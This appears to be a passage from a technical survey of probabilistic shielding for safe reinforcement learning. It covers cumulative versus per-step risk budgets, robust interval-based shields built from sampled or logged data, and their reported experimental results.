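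Whether the objection is good depends on what the 10% is meant to limit. If an operator accepts a 10% risk at each decision, that is the risk they get. But if they have promised that at most one mission in ten will end in an accident, the limit is too weak, because about one in three may. Under that promise, the first B uses all of the permitted risk, whether or not it causes an accident.

Jansen and colleagues used a relative limit instead. Their shield allows an action if its risk, multiplied by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, is no higher than the lowest risk available in that state. With $\delta=0.5$, the agent may take up to twice the lowest risk. If some action is safe, this shield blocks every risky one, so the robot can never take *Short*. If some risk is unavoidable, the total can again grow. Suppose a mission offers two avoidable 10% risks, then ends with an unavoidable 10% risk.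 At each of the two choices, the total risk from then on is 19% with the risky action and 10% with the safe one. The shield therefore allows both risky actions, and taking both brings the mission's total risk to 27.1%. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability.

### How checks at each step have performed

Könighofer and colleagues tested a shield of this kind on a drone that had to deliver a package past buildings. In each cell, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone downwind. The shield looked 20 steps ahead and had a risk limit of 0%, 3% or 5%. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to a building. With a limit of 3% or 5%, the shielded drone also flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a limit of 0%, it flew around the buildings and received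 less reward.

Lower risk limits led to fewer crashes during training. The two shields that allowed some risk also led to faster learning and higher rewards than the strictest shield or no shield. The agent could have taken a risk close to the limit at every step, but it had little reason to because the reward also penalised crashes. Checking each step is a much better safeguard for a learner that also tries to avoid accidents than for one that doesn't.

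Jansen and colleagues' results for Pac-Man show both the benefit and the limits. Their shield looked ten steps ahead, and the learner played 300 training games on each maze:

| Maze | Ghosts | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
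| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

A game ends when Pac-Man has eaten every dot or a ghost has caught him. Even with the shield, then, a ghost caught him in 16% of games in the easiest maze and nearly all games in the largest. The shield still raised his score in the largest maze because he survived longer. Jansen and colleagues explain that several ghosts can surround him, and that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to predict this.

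Looking further ahead would have taken a lot of computing time. For the largest maze, the researchers already had to solve about 269,000 separate models, which took five and a half hours on one processor core. To keep each model small, they computed the risk from each ghost separately and ignored any ghost too far away to reach Pac-Man within ten steps. They also had to learn how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes, so the probabilities in this "known" model were estimates.

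In a second test, a forklift in a warehouse had to avoid other forklifts. The shield was active only at selected crossings near the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The learner completed 16% of its training runs without a collision when no crossings were shielded, 31% with two shielded, and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little further difference, which suggests that shielding a few critical places can provide most of the safety benefit.

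Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, used a much stricter limit. Their simulated car had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. In each state, it could choose only actions after which it could still complete the turn without a collision with a probability above 99.99%. To compute these probabilities, they divided positions into steps of 2 metres and vehicle speeds into steps of 2 metres per second. These are the results with another car and a pedestrian present, over 10,000 simulated crossings:

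| Driver | Crossings with a collision | Average time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among allowed actions | 0.00% | 87 |
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42 |
| Learner with a collision penalty | 0.96% | 22 |
| Learner restricted to allowed actions | 0.00% | 28 |

Even the random driver had no collisions, so in this environment safety came from the filter rather than from learning. The penalty alone was hard to set. When Bouton and colleagues raised it to five times the reward for reaching the goal, the car stayed where it was. With only a pedestrian to avoid, the restricted learner was safer and faster than the one with a penalty.

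Bouton and colleagues write that the guarantee carries over to the trained policy. The chain shows that checking each step doesn't ensure this. With only another car present, a crossing took about 22 steps, and the rule by itself would allow a total risk of up to 0.22%, rather than the target of 0.01%. The simulations are reassuring, but ten thousand crossings without a collision show only, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 0.03%, which is three times the target.

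### Carrying the remaining budget

To keep the total within budget, the shield can track how much risk the agent may still take. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds this number to the state. The new state is a pair $(s,q)$, where $q$ is the largest probability of an accident allowed from $s$ onwards. At the start, $q$ is the whole budget.

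When the agent chooses an action $a$, it must also choose an allowance $q'(s')$ for each possible next state $s'$. The shield accepts the choice if

$$\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,q'(s')\;\le\;q\qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s')\ge\beta(s')\ \text{ for every } s'.$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from $s'$, and it equals 1 for unsafe states. The first condition keeps the average allowance from exceeding the current one. The second prevents the agent from committing to a lower risk than it can achieve.

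In the chain, the agent starts with $q=0.1$. If it takes B, it has a 10% chance of reaching the accident state, which needs an allowance of 1, so

$$0.1\times1+0.9\times q'\le0.1 .$$

The only solution is $q'=0$, so an agent that survives B has no allowance left and must take A from then on. An agent that takes A first keeps the full 10% for later. With a budget of 19%, the agent could take B twice, since the first B would leave an allowance of exactly 10%.

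The proof of the guarantee works backwards. If the risk from every next state is within its allowance, the risk from the current state is at most the average of those allowances, which the first condition keeps within $q$. Repeating this argument back to the start shows the total risk is within the budget. This holds for any policy the learner tries, even a random one, so it covers all of training. The limit applies to each run separately.

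The agent may also randomise. With a risk budget of 1%, the shield lets the robot with two routes take *Short* half the time, as a planner would after solving a linear program. The planner needs to know the rewards of 10 and 4 beforehand, but the robot can discover them while the shield keeps its risk within 1% on every trip.

The shield must use an upper bound for $\beta$. On the platform where the robot waited for rescue, ordinary value iteration greatly underestimated the risk. If the shield used that estimate, a robot with almost no risk allowance could step onto the platform and then have no way to stay within its allowance. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration.

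The best policy under the shield is also provably the best of all policies within the budget, provided that $\beta$ is exact. If $\beta$ is slightly too high, the reward is close to the best possible, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below the budget. However, the method makes the learning problem larger, because the state now includes a continuous number and the agent must choose allowances as well as actions.

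Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on six simulated tasks with budgets between 0.1% and 5%, and it kept the risk within the budget throughout training on all of them. In two grids where the agent had to get past lava, an unshielded learner went straight ahead and earned the full reward almost immediately. The shielded learner took much longer to find the safe way round but then earned almost as much. Overall, the shielded learner clearly outperformed constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian learner, which met the safety limit but didn't earn a good reward on every task. The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with one ghost, a budget of 1% and games of up to 1,000 steps. Its safety model left out the coins but still had more than 100,000 states.

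### When the best risk to take depends on something outside the model

The result about the best policy assumes that the shield's model covers the full dynamics. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say their definitions also apply to a model of only the safety-relevant part. With such a model, the safety guarantee still holds, but the agent may earn less reward than the best safe policy would. An example from Simão and colleagues shows why.

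An agent is in a common situation with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1. In either situation, it can choose a costly action, with a cost of 1, or a free one. Only the costly action earns a reward of 1 in the common situation, and only the free action does in the rare one. The expected cost must not exceed 0.1. The safety model merges the two situations because each action has the same cost in both.

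| What the agent does | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the costly action 10% of the time in both situations | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Takes it 10% of the time in the common situation, never in the rare one | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Takes it 11.1% of the time in the common situation, never in the rare one | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A shield built from only the merged model has to limit the costly action to 10% in both situations, so the agent's reward is at most 0.19. To reach 0.20, the agent must leave its allowance unused in the rare situation and use it in the common one. Doing this safely requires the probability of each situation, which the safety model doesn't contain.

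AlwaysSafe, the algorithm of Simão and colleagues, learns the missing probabilities without exceeding the limit during learning. It starts with a policy that treats merged states alike, which is safe however little the agent has learned. Meanwhile, it estimates the full dynamics and computes a more detailed policy from them. That policy can be unsafe if it is based on a favourable estimate. Suppose the common situation is known only to have a probability between 0.8 and 1, and the algorithm plans as if it were 0.8. It would then take the costly action 12.5% of the time there, and the true expected cost would be 0.1125, above the limit.

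AlwaysSafe therefore calculates the highest cost the detailed policy could have under any dynamics that fit the data, and uses the policy only if that cost is within the limit. If the policy fails this test, one version of the algorithm plans again with stricter limits until it finds a policy that passes. At a chosen confidence level, every policy the algorithm uses during training has an expected cost within the original limit.

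Of the versions with a safety guarantee, only the one with the adjustable limit reached the best possible reward in this example and in another small problem with three states. OptCMDP, a comparison algorithm with no safety model, exceeded the cost limit, and in the cliff problem it did so for hundreds of episodes. These results are averages over 100 runs. The problems are tiny, and the limit applies to average cost rather than to individual runs, but the agent did learn the best safe behaviour from a partial model without exceeding that limit during learning.

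### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

An absolute shield is safe with any learner and never interferes with a safe policy. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield can't always have both properties if the requirement allows some risk. For every risk budget strictly between 0 and 1, they construct an MDP with five states in which no shield has both, even if it remembers everything the agent has done so far.

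In their example, the risk budget is 50%, and a robot enters the left or the right room with probability one half each. Each room has a safe button and a dangerous one, and the dangerous button always causes an accident. A policy that presses the dangerous button only in the left room has a risk of exactly 50%, so it is safe, and so is a policy that presses it only in the right room.

A shield that never interferes with a safe policy must allow the dangerous button in the left room, because the robot may be following the first of these policies, and in the right room, because the robot may be following the second. But then the shield also allows a policy that presses the dangerous button in both rooms and always has an accident. When the robot is in the left room, the shield can't observe what the robot would have done in the right one.

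The budget-carrying shield avoids this problem by requiring more information. Before the robot knows which room it will enter, it must divide its allowance of 50% between them. It may choose 100% for one room and 0% for the other, or 50% for each, but not 100% for both. Every safe policy corresponds to a division of this kind. This works for a learner trained together with its shield. A finished policy that only proposes one action at a time doesn't specify how it would act elsewhere, so its shield has to make an assumption about that.

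Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield takes the agent to have been as safe as possible everywhere else. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken on the current run,

$$\sum_{k}\Pr(\text{reaching step }k)\,\big[\text{risk of the choice at }k-\text{lowest achievable risk at }k\big],$$

and allows a choice as long as this sum stays within the budget minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. Their pessimistic shield takes the agent to have been as dangerous as possible everywhere else, and allows a risky choice only after enough safe ones on the current run.

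| Shield | Chain with a 10% budget | Two rooms with a 50% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Allows B once, at any step | Allows the dangerous button in both rooms, risk up to 100% |
| Pessimistic | Allows B only at the last step | Blocks the dangerous button in both rooms, risk 0% |

The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can allow unsafe ones. The pessimistic shield is always safe but often blocks safe policies. In experiments, it allowed about the same actions as an absolute shield.

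Heck and colleagues describe a third kind of shield, called saturated, that lies between these two. A saturated shield is safe, but allowing even one more policy would make it unsafe. In the example, one saturated shield allows the dangerous button only in the left room, and another allows it only in the right room. Mixed versions allow it with probability up to $p$ in the left room and up to $1-p$ in the right. Saturated shields always exist, but there are usually many, so somebody has to decide which safe policies to give up.

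Heck and colleagues use the agent's own behaviour to choose what the shield allows. Their method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of choices the agent has proposed. It adds each choice to the shield if the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would allow stays within the budget. The order of the log affects which choices are added. If the dangerous button in the left room comes first, the method allows it and then has to reject the one in the right room.

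The method can also start without a log and run while the agent acts, but it must then wait until an episode ends before allowing anything new. If it updated the shield during an episode, it would let the robot press the dangerous button in whichever room it was in, and every run would end in an accident.

The tests of these shields included a power management problem and two drone delivery grids. The agent in the table was trained only for reward, and the risk budget was 20%. Each entry gives the risk of an accident, followed in brackets by the share of actions the shield allowed. The "fixed margin" shield blocks actions whose risk is too far above the lowest achievable risk, but it does not guarantee a limit on the total risk.

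| Environment | No shield | Absolute | Fixed margin | Built from a log | Built while acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 9.7% (91%) | 6.2% (87%) |
| Smaller drone grid | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 20.0% (66%) | 16.0% (54%) |
| Larger drone grid | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 20.0% (74%) | 19.7% (73%) |

The fixed-margin shield blocked nothing in the first two environments and left the risk above the budget. In the larger drone grid, it happened to have a lower risk and block fewer actions than the guaranteed shields. An engineer would have to compute the risk for each agent to know which outcome had occurred. The shields built from a log or while the agent acted stayed within the budget every time and allowed far more actions than the absolute shield in the drone grids.

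Their main drawback is the amount of data they need. In most cases, they needed up to about 40,000 recorded choices to come close to their final level of permissiveness. Versions that ignored the history needed fewer choices in some cases but often blocked many more actions. Speed was less of a problem, as even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second. Heck and colleagues assume that the complete MDP is known. They expect their method to work with only the safety-relevant part of the MDP too, but say that the guarantees will then need careful treatment.

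## Knowing which transitions are possible and estimating their probabilities

Engineers seldom know the exact probabilities that a probabilistic shield needs, such as the chance that a gust pushes a drone into a wall, but they often know which outcomes are possible. For example, a robot on rough ground either arrives or falls, and a drone in a light wind drifts at most one cell off course. If the engineers also have records of what each action led to, they can replace each unknown probability with a range that very likely contains it and plan for the worst values in those ranges. The resulting guarantee holds at a stated confidence level, and the shield restricts the agent less as more data come in.

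### From counts to a range

Suppose a record of 200 trips on *Short* contains 4 falls, and the risk budget is 5%. The observed frequency is 2%, well within the budget, but a more dangerous route could also have produced only 4 falls. In their work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues deal with this by computing a Clopper-Pearson interval. The engineers first choose an error probability $\tau$. For $k$ falls in $n$ trips, the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer falls would occur with probability $\tau/2$. The lower limit is the value at which $k$ or more falls would occur with probability $\tau/2$. As a formula, the interval is

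$$\Big[\,B^{-1}\big(\tfrac{\tau}{2};\,k,\,n-k+1\big),\;\; B^{-1}\big(1-\tfrac{\tau}{2};\,k+1,\,n-k\big)\Big],$$

where $B^{-1}(x;a,b)$ is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has a share $x$ of its probability. The lower limit is 0 if there were no falls, and the upper limit is 1 if every trip ended in one. Whatever the true $p$ is, the interval contains it with probability at least $1-\tau$.

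| Falls | Trips | Lower limit, 95% confidence | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 0.55% | 5.04% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.23% | 3.07% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 1.73% | 2.29% |

With 4 falls in 200 trips, the upper limit is just above 5%, so the engineers can't approve the route. With 20 falls in 1,000 trips, they can. Because they only care about the upper limit, they could assign the whole 5% error probability to it instead of splitting it between the upper and lower limits. The upper limit for 4 falls in 200 trips would then be about 4.5%, and the route would pass. But they must choose the method before they see the record, because choosing the more convenient one afterwards raises the chance of error.

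A simpler formula, Hoeffding's bound, gives an interval that extends on both sides of the observed frequency by

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2n}} .$$

The Hoeffding interval has the same width whether the event is rare or common, so it is wider than necessary for rare events. For 1,000 trips it adds 4.3 percentage points to the observed 2%, giving an upper limit of 6.3%, about twice the Clopper-Pearson limit.

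### Planning for the worst values

An interval MDP is an MDP in which each possible transition has an interval of probabilities instead of a single probability. It represents every MDP whose transition probabilities lie in those intervals. A robust MDP is more general because it allows any set of possible distributions for each state and action.

To find the lowest risk that an agent can be sure of, a planner uses almost the same recursion as for a known model. The only change is that, after the agent picks an action, an imaginary opponent picks the most harmful distribution in the set $\mathcal P(s,a)$:

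$$w_h(s)=\min_a\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}P(s')\,w_{h-1}(s').$$

The opponent's choice is easy to compute when the probabilities are given as intervals. Suppose an action can lead to a shelter, a ledge or a fall, and that the risks from there on are 0, 0.1 and 1. The probability intervals are 0.78 to 0.90 for the shelter, 0.08 to 0.20 for the ledge and 0.01 to 0.05 for the fall. The opponent first gives each outcome its lower limit, which adds up to 0.87. It then assigns the remaining 0.13, starting with the worst outcome. It adds 0.04 to the fall, which brings it to its upper limit, and the other 0.09 to the ledge. The worst-case risk is $0.05\times1+0.17\times0.1=0.067$. PRISM and Storm can do such calculations for whole models.

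On the icy slope, suppose the engineers tried each of the three risky actions 1,000 times and saw exactly the expected number of falls: 10 for *Hold*, 20 for *Climb* and 10 for crossing from the ledge. The upper limits are 1.83%, 3.07% and 1.83%. Climbing at once then has a worst-case risk of

$$0.0307+0.9693\times0.0183\approx 4.8\%,$$

compared with a true risk of just under 3%. If the budget were 4%, the planner would report that it can't guarantee a safe climb, although climbing is in fact safe enough. More data would settle the matter.

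With a certain probability, all the intervals contain the true values. If they do, the real environment is one of the MDPs that the planner considered, so no policy can be riskier in reality than in its worst case among those MDPs. The guarantee therefore holds with that probability for all policies at once, including those that a learner tries during training. If any interval misses its true value, the guarantee may fail for all of them.

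Planning for the worst everywhere at once is also very pessimistic. Say a mission has 20 steps, each with a true risk of 0.1%, and the engineers saw one accident in 1,000 tries at each step. The true risk of the mission is 2%, but the upper limit for each step is 0.56%, which gives a worst-case risk of 10.6% for the mission. It's very unlikely that all 20 records were misleading in the same direction. The engineers could pool the records only if they knew that the 20 steps were alike. They would then have 20 accidents in 20,000 tries, and the worst case would drop to 3%.

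### The cost of covering a whole model

The chance that at least one interval misses its true value can be as high as the sum of the intervals' individual chances of missing. The three intervals on the slope each hold with 95% confidence, so the confidence that all three hold is only guaranteed to be at least 85%. For a larger model, engineers divide the overall error probability they can accept by the number of transitions to get the error probability allowed for each interval.

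Take a model with 4,000 state-action pairs and five possible outcomes for each, or 20,000 transitions in all. For an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may miss with probability $0.05/20{,}000=0.0000025$. Hoeffding's bound then requires

$$n=\frac{\ln(2/0.0000025)}{2\times0.01^2}\approx 68{,}000$$

samples of each pair to get every probability right to within 0.01. For all 4,000 pairs, that is about 270 million samples. A robot that tried one action per second would need more than eight years.

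A single interval with 95% confidence would need about 18,000 samples, and requiring the intervals for all 20,000 transitions to hold at once increases the number per pair by a factor of less than four. The number of pairs and the required accuracy matter much more. An error of 0.01 per step is too large for a long mission because it could leave a 63% risk undetected over 100 steps. Reducing the error to 0.0001 would require 10,000 times as many samples.

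The Clopper-Pearson interval can reduce the number of samples needed. For an outcome seen in 2% of tries, it reaches an accuracy of 0.01 at the same confidence with roughly 6,000 samples. Engineers also need intervals only for the dynamics that affect safety, not for those that affect only reward.

### When nobody knows which transitions exist

So far the engineers have known the transition graph. For *Long*, the graph contains no transition to a fall, so the risk is zero and no data are needed. Without the graph, they have to estimate the risk from past trips. After 1,000 trips on *Long* without a fall, the upper limit on the risk of a fall is 0.37% per trip, or 31% over 100 trips. More trips without a fall would lower the limit but never to zero, so, as with the slow leak, the worst-case risk over an unlimited number of trips stays at 100%.

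A minimum transition probability, $p_{\min}$, closes this gap. If every transition that can happen at all has at least this probability, an outcome that stays away long enough probably doesn't exist. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, use this argument to decide when a group of states has no way out. The chance of missing an existing transition in $n$ tries is at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$, so to keep it below $\delta$ they need

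$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}.$$

With $p_{\min}=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is 299 tries, the same number needed to show that a fall risk is at most 1%. If the error probability is instead 0.0000025, as in the larger model, 1,284 tries are needed. With that same error probability and a $p_{\min}$ of one in a million, about 13 million are needed.

The assumption also limits how many outcomes an action can have. If each outcome has a probability of at least 0.01, there are at most 100. Ashok and colleagues use this limit to divide up the error probability when they don't know the graph. For 4,000 state-action pairs, this means allowing for 400,000 possible transitions instead of 20,000. The number of samples needed per pair grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions, so it rises from 68,000 to about 83,000.

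In practice, not knowing the graph makes a much bigger difference than this. Ashok and colleagues ran two versions of their algorithm for 30 minutes on 16 test problems, some with an opponent. They gave one version the number of outcomes each action has, so it could stop looking for more once it had found them all. They gave the other only $p_{\min}$. Each version produced an interval for the best achievable probability of reaching a goal.

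| What the algorithm knew | Interval narrower than 0.01 | Interval narrower than 0.1 | No information (width 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outcomes of each action | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Only the minimum probability | 2 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

Even the weaker results were a large improvement. On a toy problem, an earlier algorithm with the same kind of guarantee would have taken more than a billion steps before its first update, while the new algorithm could lower its upper bound after five samples.

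Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a different test for overlooked transitions. They add up the lower limits on the probabilities of all the outcomes seen so far. If the sum is more than $1-p_{\min}$, the remaining probability is less than $p_{\min}$, so there can't be another outcome. This test is correct but needs more data than counting does. For the 1,000 trips on *Short*, the lower limits are 96.93% for arriving and 1.23% for falling, which leaves 1.84%. The test therefore can't rule out a third outcome with a probability of 1%, even though the chance of not seeing such an outcome in 1,000 trips is only 0.004%.

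Ashok and colleagues call a known $p_{\min}$ a "relatively light assumption" in many realistic settings. Their examples include chemical reactions, where researchers typically know bounds on the rates, and models in PRISM's language, where anyone can read the smallest probability from the text. The assumption seems heavier for an outdoor robot, because $p_{\min}$ must also be right for transitions nobody has seen, and records of past trips can't confirm that.

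### A shield for every MDP in the set

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine interval estimates with the shield that tracks how much risk the agent may still take. With known probabilities, the average allowance for the next state must not exceed the current allowance $q$. In the robust version, this has to hold for the worst distribution in the set. If the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\rho(a)$ and assigns an allowance $q'_a(s')$ to each next state, the condition is

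$$\sum_a\rho(a)\,\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,q'_a(s')\;\le\;q .$$

As before, no allowance may be smaller than a bound on the lowest achievable risk, which now comes from the worst-case recursion.

For the robot with two routes and a budget of 1%, the condition says that the probability of taking *Short*, multiplied by the upper limit for a fall, may be at most 1%. More data lower the limit, so the robot may take the better route more often:

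| Record of *Short* trips | Share of trips on *Short* | True risk per trip | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 falls in 200 | 20% | 0.40% | 5.2 |
| 20 falls in 1,000 | 33% | 0.65% | 5.9 |
| 200 falls in 10,000 | 44% | 0.87% | 6.5 |
| True probability known | 50% | 1.00% | 6.9 |

The robot uses less than its full budget while the estimate is uncertain. Producing the third row also required accepting 200 falls.

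The paper proves four theorems about this shield. The first is that if the worst-case risk from the start state is within the budget, an agent that has obeyed the shield always has some allowed way to continue, and its total risk stays within the budget in every MDP in the set. The second is that for any policy that is safe in all those MDPs, the shield allows one that earns nearly as much reward. This requires the worst-case risk from the start state to be strictly below the budget. If the safety model merges states, the merged history must also reveal the full history. In Pac-Man, for example, the safety model can leave out the coins because Pac-Man's path shows which ones he has collected. In the earlier example with a common and a rare situation, merging hides which one occurred, so the condition fails.

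The third theorem extends the safety guarantee to the real, unknown MDP. The learned set contains that MDP with the chosen confidence, and if it does, every policy that obeys the shield stays within the budget from the first training step.

The fourth theorem bounds how much reward the agent loses compared with the best safe policy for the real MDP. Suppose the total reward always lies between $-B$ and $B$ and the planner has computed the worst-case risks exactly. Then the loss is at most

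$$2B\,\frac{\eta H}{\kappa+\eta H}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the largest distance between a true distribution and any in the learned set, $H$ is a bound on the expected number of steps until a run's outcome is settled, and $\kappa$ is the most cautious policy's safety margin. The loss goes to zero as the data improve, but slowly. With $H=100$, $\kappa=0.02$ and $\eta=0.01$, the bound is $1.96B$, which is almost uninformative because two rewards can't differ by more than $2B$. Reducing it to 5% of $B$ would require probabilities accurate to within about five in a million. In the experiments, the shields did far better than the bound.

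### What the shields did with few samples

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields with four levels of knowledge. The first had the true probabilities. The second used point estimates, treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. The other two used intervals with an overall confidence of 95%, one with a known transition graph and one with only a known $p_{\min}$. All but the first relied on between 10 and 20,000 simulated samples per state-action pair.

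There were three environments, each in two versions:

- In *media streaming*, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty, and can fill it slowly or fast. In the first version it may use the fast setting at most 50 times in 100 steps. In the second, the fast setting tends to raise a "danger level" that must stay below a limit.
- *Colour bomb* is a grid of 15 by 15 cells with slippery ground, coloured goals and bombs. In one version the agent must avoid the bombs. In the other it may touch one, provided that it gets to a medic within ten steps and stays there for one more.
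- *Pac-Man* has one ghost and a map with 28 free cells. In the second version, Pac-Man's moves go wrong 10% of the time.

The accepted probability of a violation was 1% in the version with medics, 5% in ordinary Pac-Man and 50% in the other four.

In the tests, both interval-based shields met the safety requirement whenever they could be constructed. With few samples, they were much safer than required and earned less reward. As the number of samples increased, their reward approached that of the shield with the true probabilities. In slippery Pac-Man, the smallest sample sizes left the intervals so wide that no policy could meet the requirement in the worst case, so no shield could be constructed. The version without the graph also needed a minimum number of samples to rule out hidden transitions.

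The shield with point estimates often earned a high reward, but it frequently broke the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes, for example in ordinary Pac-Man.

A small sample can make a risky route look safe, as in the earlier example of 30 trips without a fall, and this is more likely when there are several routes to choose from. With ten routes, each with a 5% risk of a fall, and 20 sample trips on each, there is a 99% chance that at least one route has no falls in its sample. A learner looking for permitted shortcuts is likely to choose that route. The errors in the estimates therefore don't cancel out, because the learner favors routes whose risk is underestimated. Intervals prevent this, since the upper limit on the risk is still about 17% after 20 trips without a fall.

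The measured safety of the interval-based shields is weak evidence by itself. Each evaluation consisted of 15 episodes, and the results are averages over three training runs. If an evaluation has no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk is still 18%. A policy that violated the requirement in 10% of episodes, twice the limit in ordinary Pac-Man, would have a 21% chance of completing an evaluation without a violation. Fifteen episodes are more useful for detecting a bad shield than for confirming a good one, because three or more violations would occur less than 4% of the time if the true risk were 5%. The evidence for the safety of the interval-based shields therefore comes mostly from the theorems, and the experiments mainly show that the shields leave the agent enough freedom to earn a decent reward.

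All the samples in these experiments came from a simulator, where the researchers could try every action in every state as often as they liked. The 95% confidence therefore applies to the simulator's probabilities, not necessarily to those of a real robot.

### Data from a log

A log records the real system, but the engineers can't choose what is in it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) computes a shield from such a fixed dataset. It assumes that the transition graph, the unsafe states and the target states that the agent should reach are known. It uses Hoeffding's bound to construct an interval MDP from the log. The shield then allows an action if, in the worst case, the agent could still reach a target with probability greater than $1-\theta$ without entering an unsafe state first.

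The theorem guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that every action the shield allows also meets this condition in the real MDP. The guarantee applies to each decision separately and does not count risks the agent has already taken, so the risk of a whole run can be larger than $\theta$, as in the chain where an agent used its 10% budget four times. The theorem also assumes that at least one action passes in every state. In a state where none does, the shield allows the actions whose worst-case risk is close to the lowest available.

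With a small log, the method probably relies heavily on the fallback. One of the four test problems consists of random MDPs with 50 states, four actions and four outcomes per action, or up to 800 transitions. At the 90% confidence used in the tests, ten samples of an action give intervals that extend 0.7 to either side of the estimate. Reducing this to 0.05 takes about 1,900 samples. Until then, few actions that might lead into a trap can satisfy a 20% limit.

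The shield was nevertheless most useful when data were scarce. Galesloot and colleagues added it to two existing methods that try to improve on the policy that produced the log, and ran each experiment 1,000 times. With small datasets, the shielded versions collected more reward on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In the largest problem, a version of Pac-Man with two ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, the shielded agents avoided the holes even with little data, but needed more data to reach the goal as well.

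These results measure average reward, not how often a policy reaches an unsafe state. In all four problems unsafe states carry a negative reward, so a policy with a negative average must sometimes reach one. A policy with a positive average can still be unsafe, because the reward from usually reaching the goal can outweigh occasional failures.

More data can also make behaviour riskier. In some of the problems, the policy that generated the logged data performed worse under the shield as the dataset grew. The intervals narrowed, so more actions met the shield's fixed limit, and the policy, which was partly random, used them. Galesloot and colleagues found it hard to choose one limit that suits both small and large datasets.

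A shield built from a log can only permit actions that the log contains, so if the log has no *Short* trips, the shield blocks *Short* regardless of its true risk. To be useful, a log must therefore include risky actions, as the logs from the partly random policies in these tests did.

### Learning the probabilities while acting

Without a simulator or a log, the agent has to collect the data itself, and do so safely. E4, an algorithm from 2022, is designed to do this in constrained MDPs. It extends an older method, E3, which divides states into known ones, where the agent has tried every action often enough for good estimates, and unknown ones. In known states, E4 either follows the best policy it has found or heads for an unknown state. In unknown states, it tries the actions in turn, but switches to an escape policy that leads back to known states as soon as the expected cost might otherwise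 exceed the limit. It plans this escape policy for the worst transition probabilities that fit the data.

With high probability, E4 keeps the expected cost of the whole learning process within the limit and finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states and the other usual quantities. But its assumptions exclude the hardest cases. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other in a limited expected time, which rules out traps. The cost limit must also be at least as large as the highest cost of a single action, so E4 doesn't apply if a fall costs 1 and the limit is 0.01. It suits costs that build up gradually, such as wear or energy use.

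Brorholt and colleagues place fewer restrictions on the environment but don't guarantee safety during training. Their agent knows the transition graph and starts each episode from the same state. While the agent learns by trial and error, a second program counts the transitions, re-estimates the model every 1,000 episodes and computes a new shield from it. In the standard setting, the shield blocks actions with a risk above 5% over the next 100 steps. If every action exceeds that limit, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

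A pessimistic shield can prevent the robot from collecting data that would narrow the risk intervals. As with the risk table whose entries started at 1, the robot never tries *Short*, so the interval for the probability of a fall there never shrinks. An optimistic shield uses the lowest risk in the interval instead of the highest. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the pessimistic shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it. But an optimistic shield allows a dangerous action until enough accidents have happened. With a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval and a limit of 5%, it wouldn't block *Short* until the robot had fallen at least twice, even if every trip ended in a fall.

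Brorholt and colleagues mostly use the pessimistic shield, but at each step the agent has a 5% chance of picking at random from all actions, including those the shield would block. The robot would then take *Short* on one trip in 40, so it would need about 8,000 trips to collect 200 samples. In two of the five test environments, agents missed better routes when they had to obey the shield even while exploring.

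The adaptive shield greatly reduced accidents where the reward encouraged risky behaviour. In the "gravity" environment, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints around a gravity well that may pull it in. Without a shield, the final policy earned 30.35 on average but was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With the adaptive shield, it earned 8.27 and was unsafe in 3.9%. With a shield that used the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 and was unsafe in 4.5%, so not knowing the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half at a similar level of risk.

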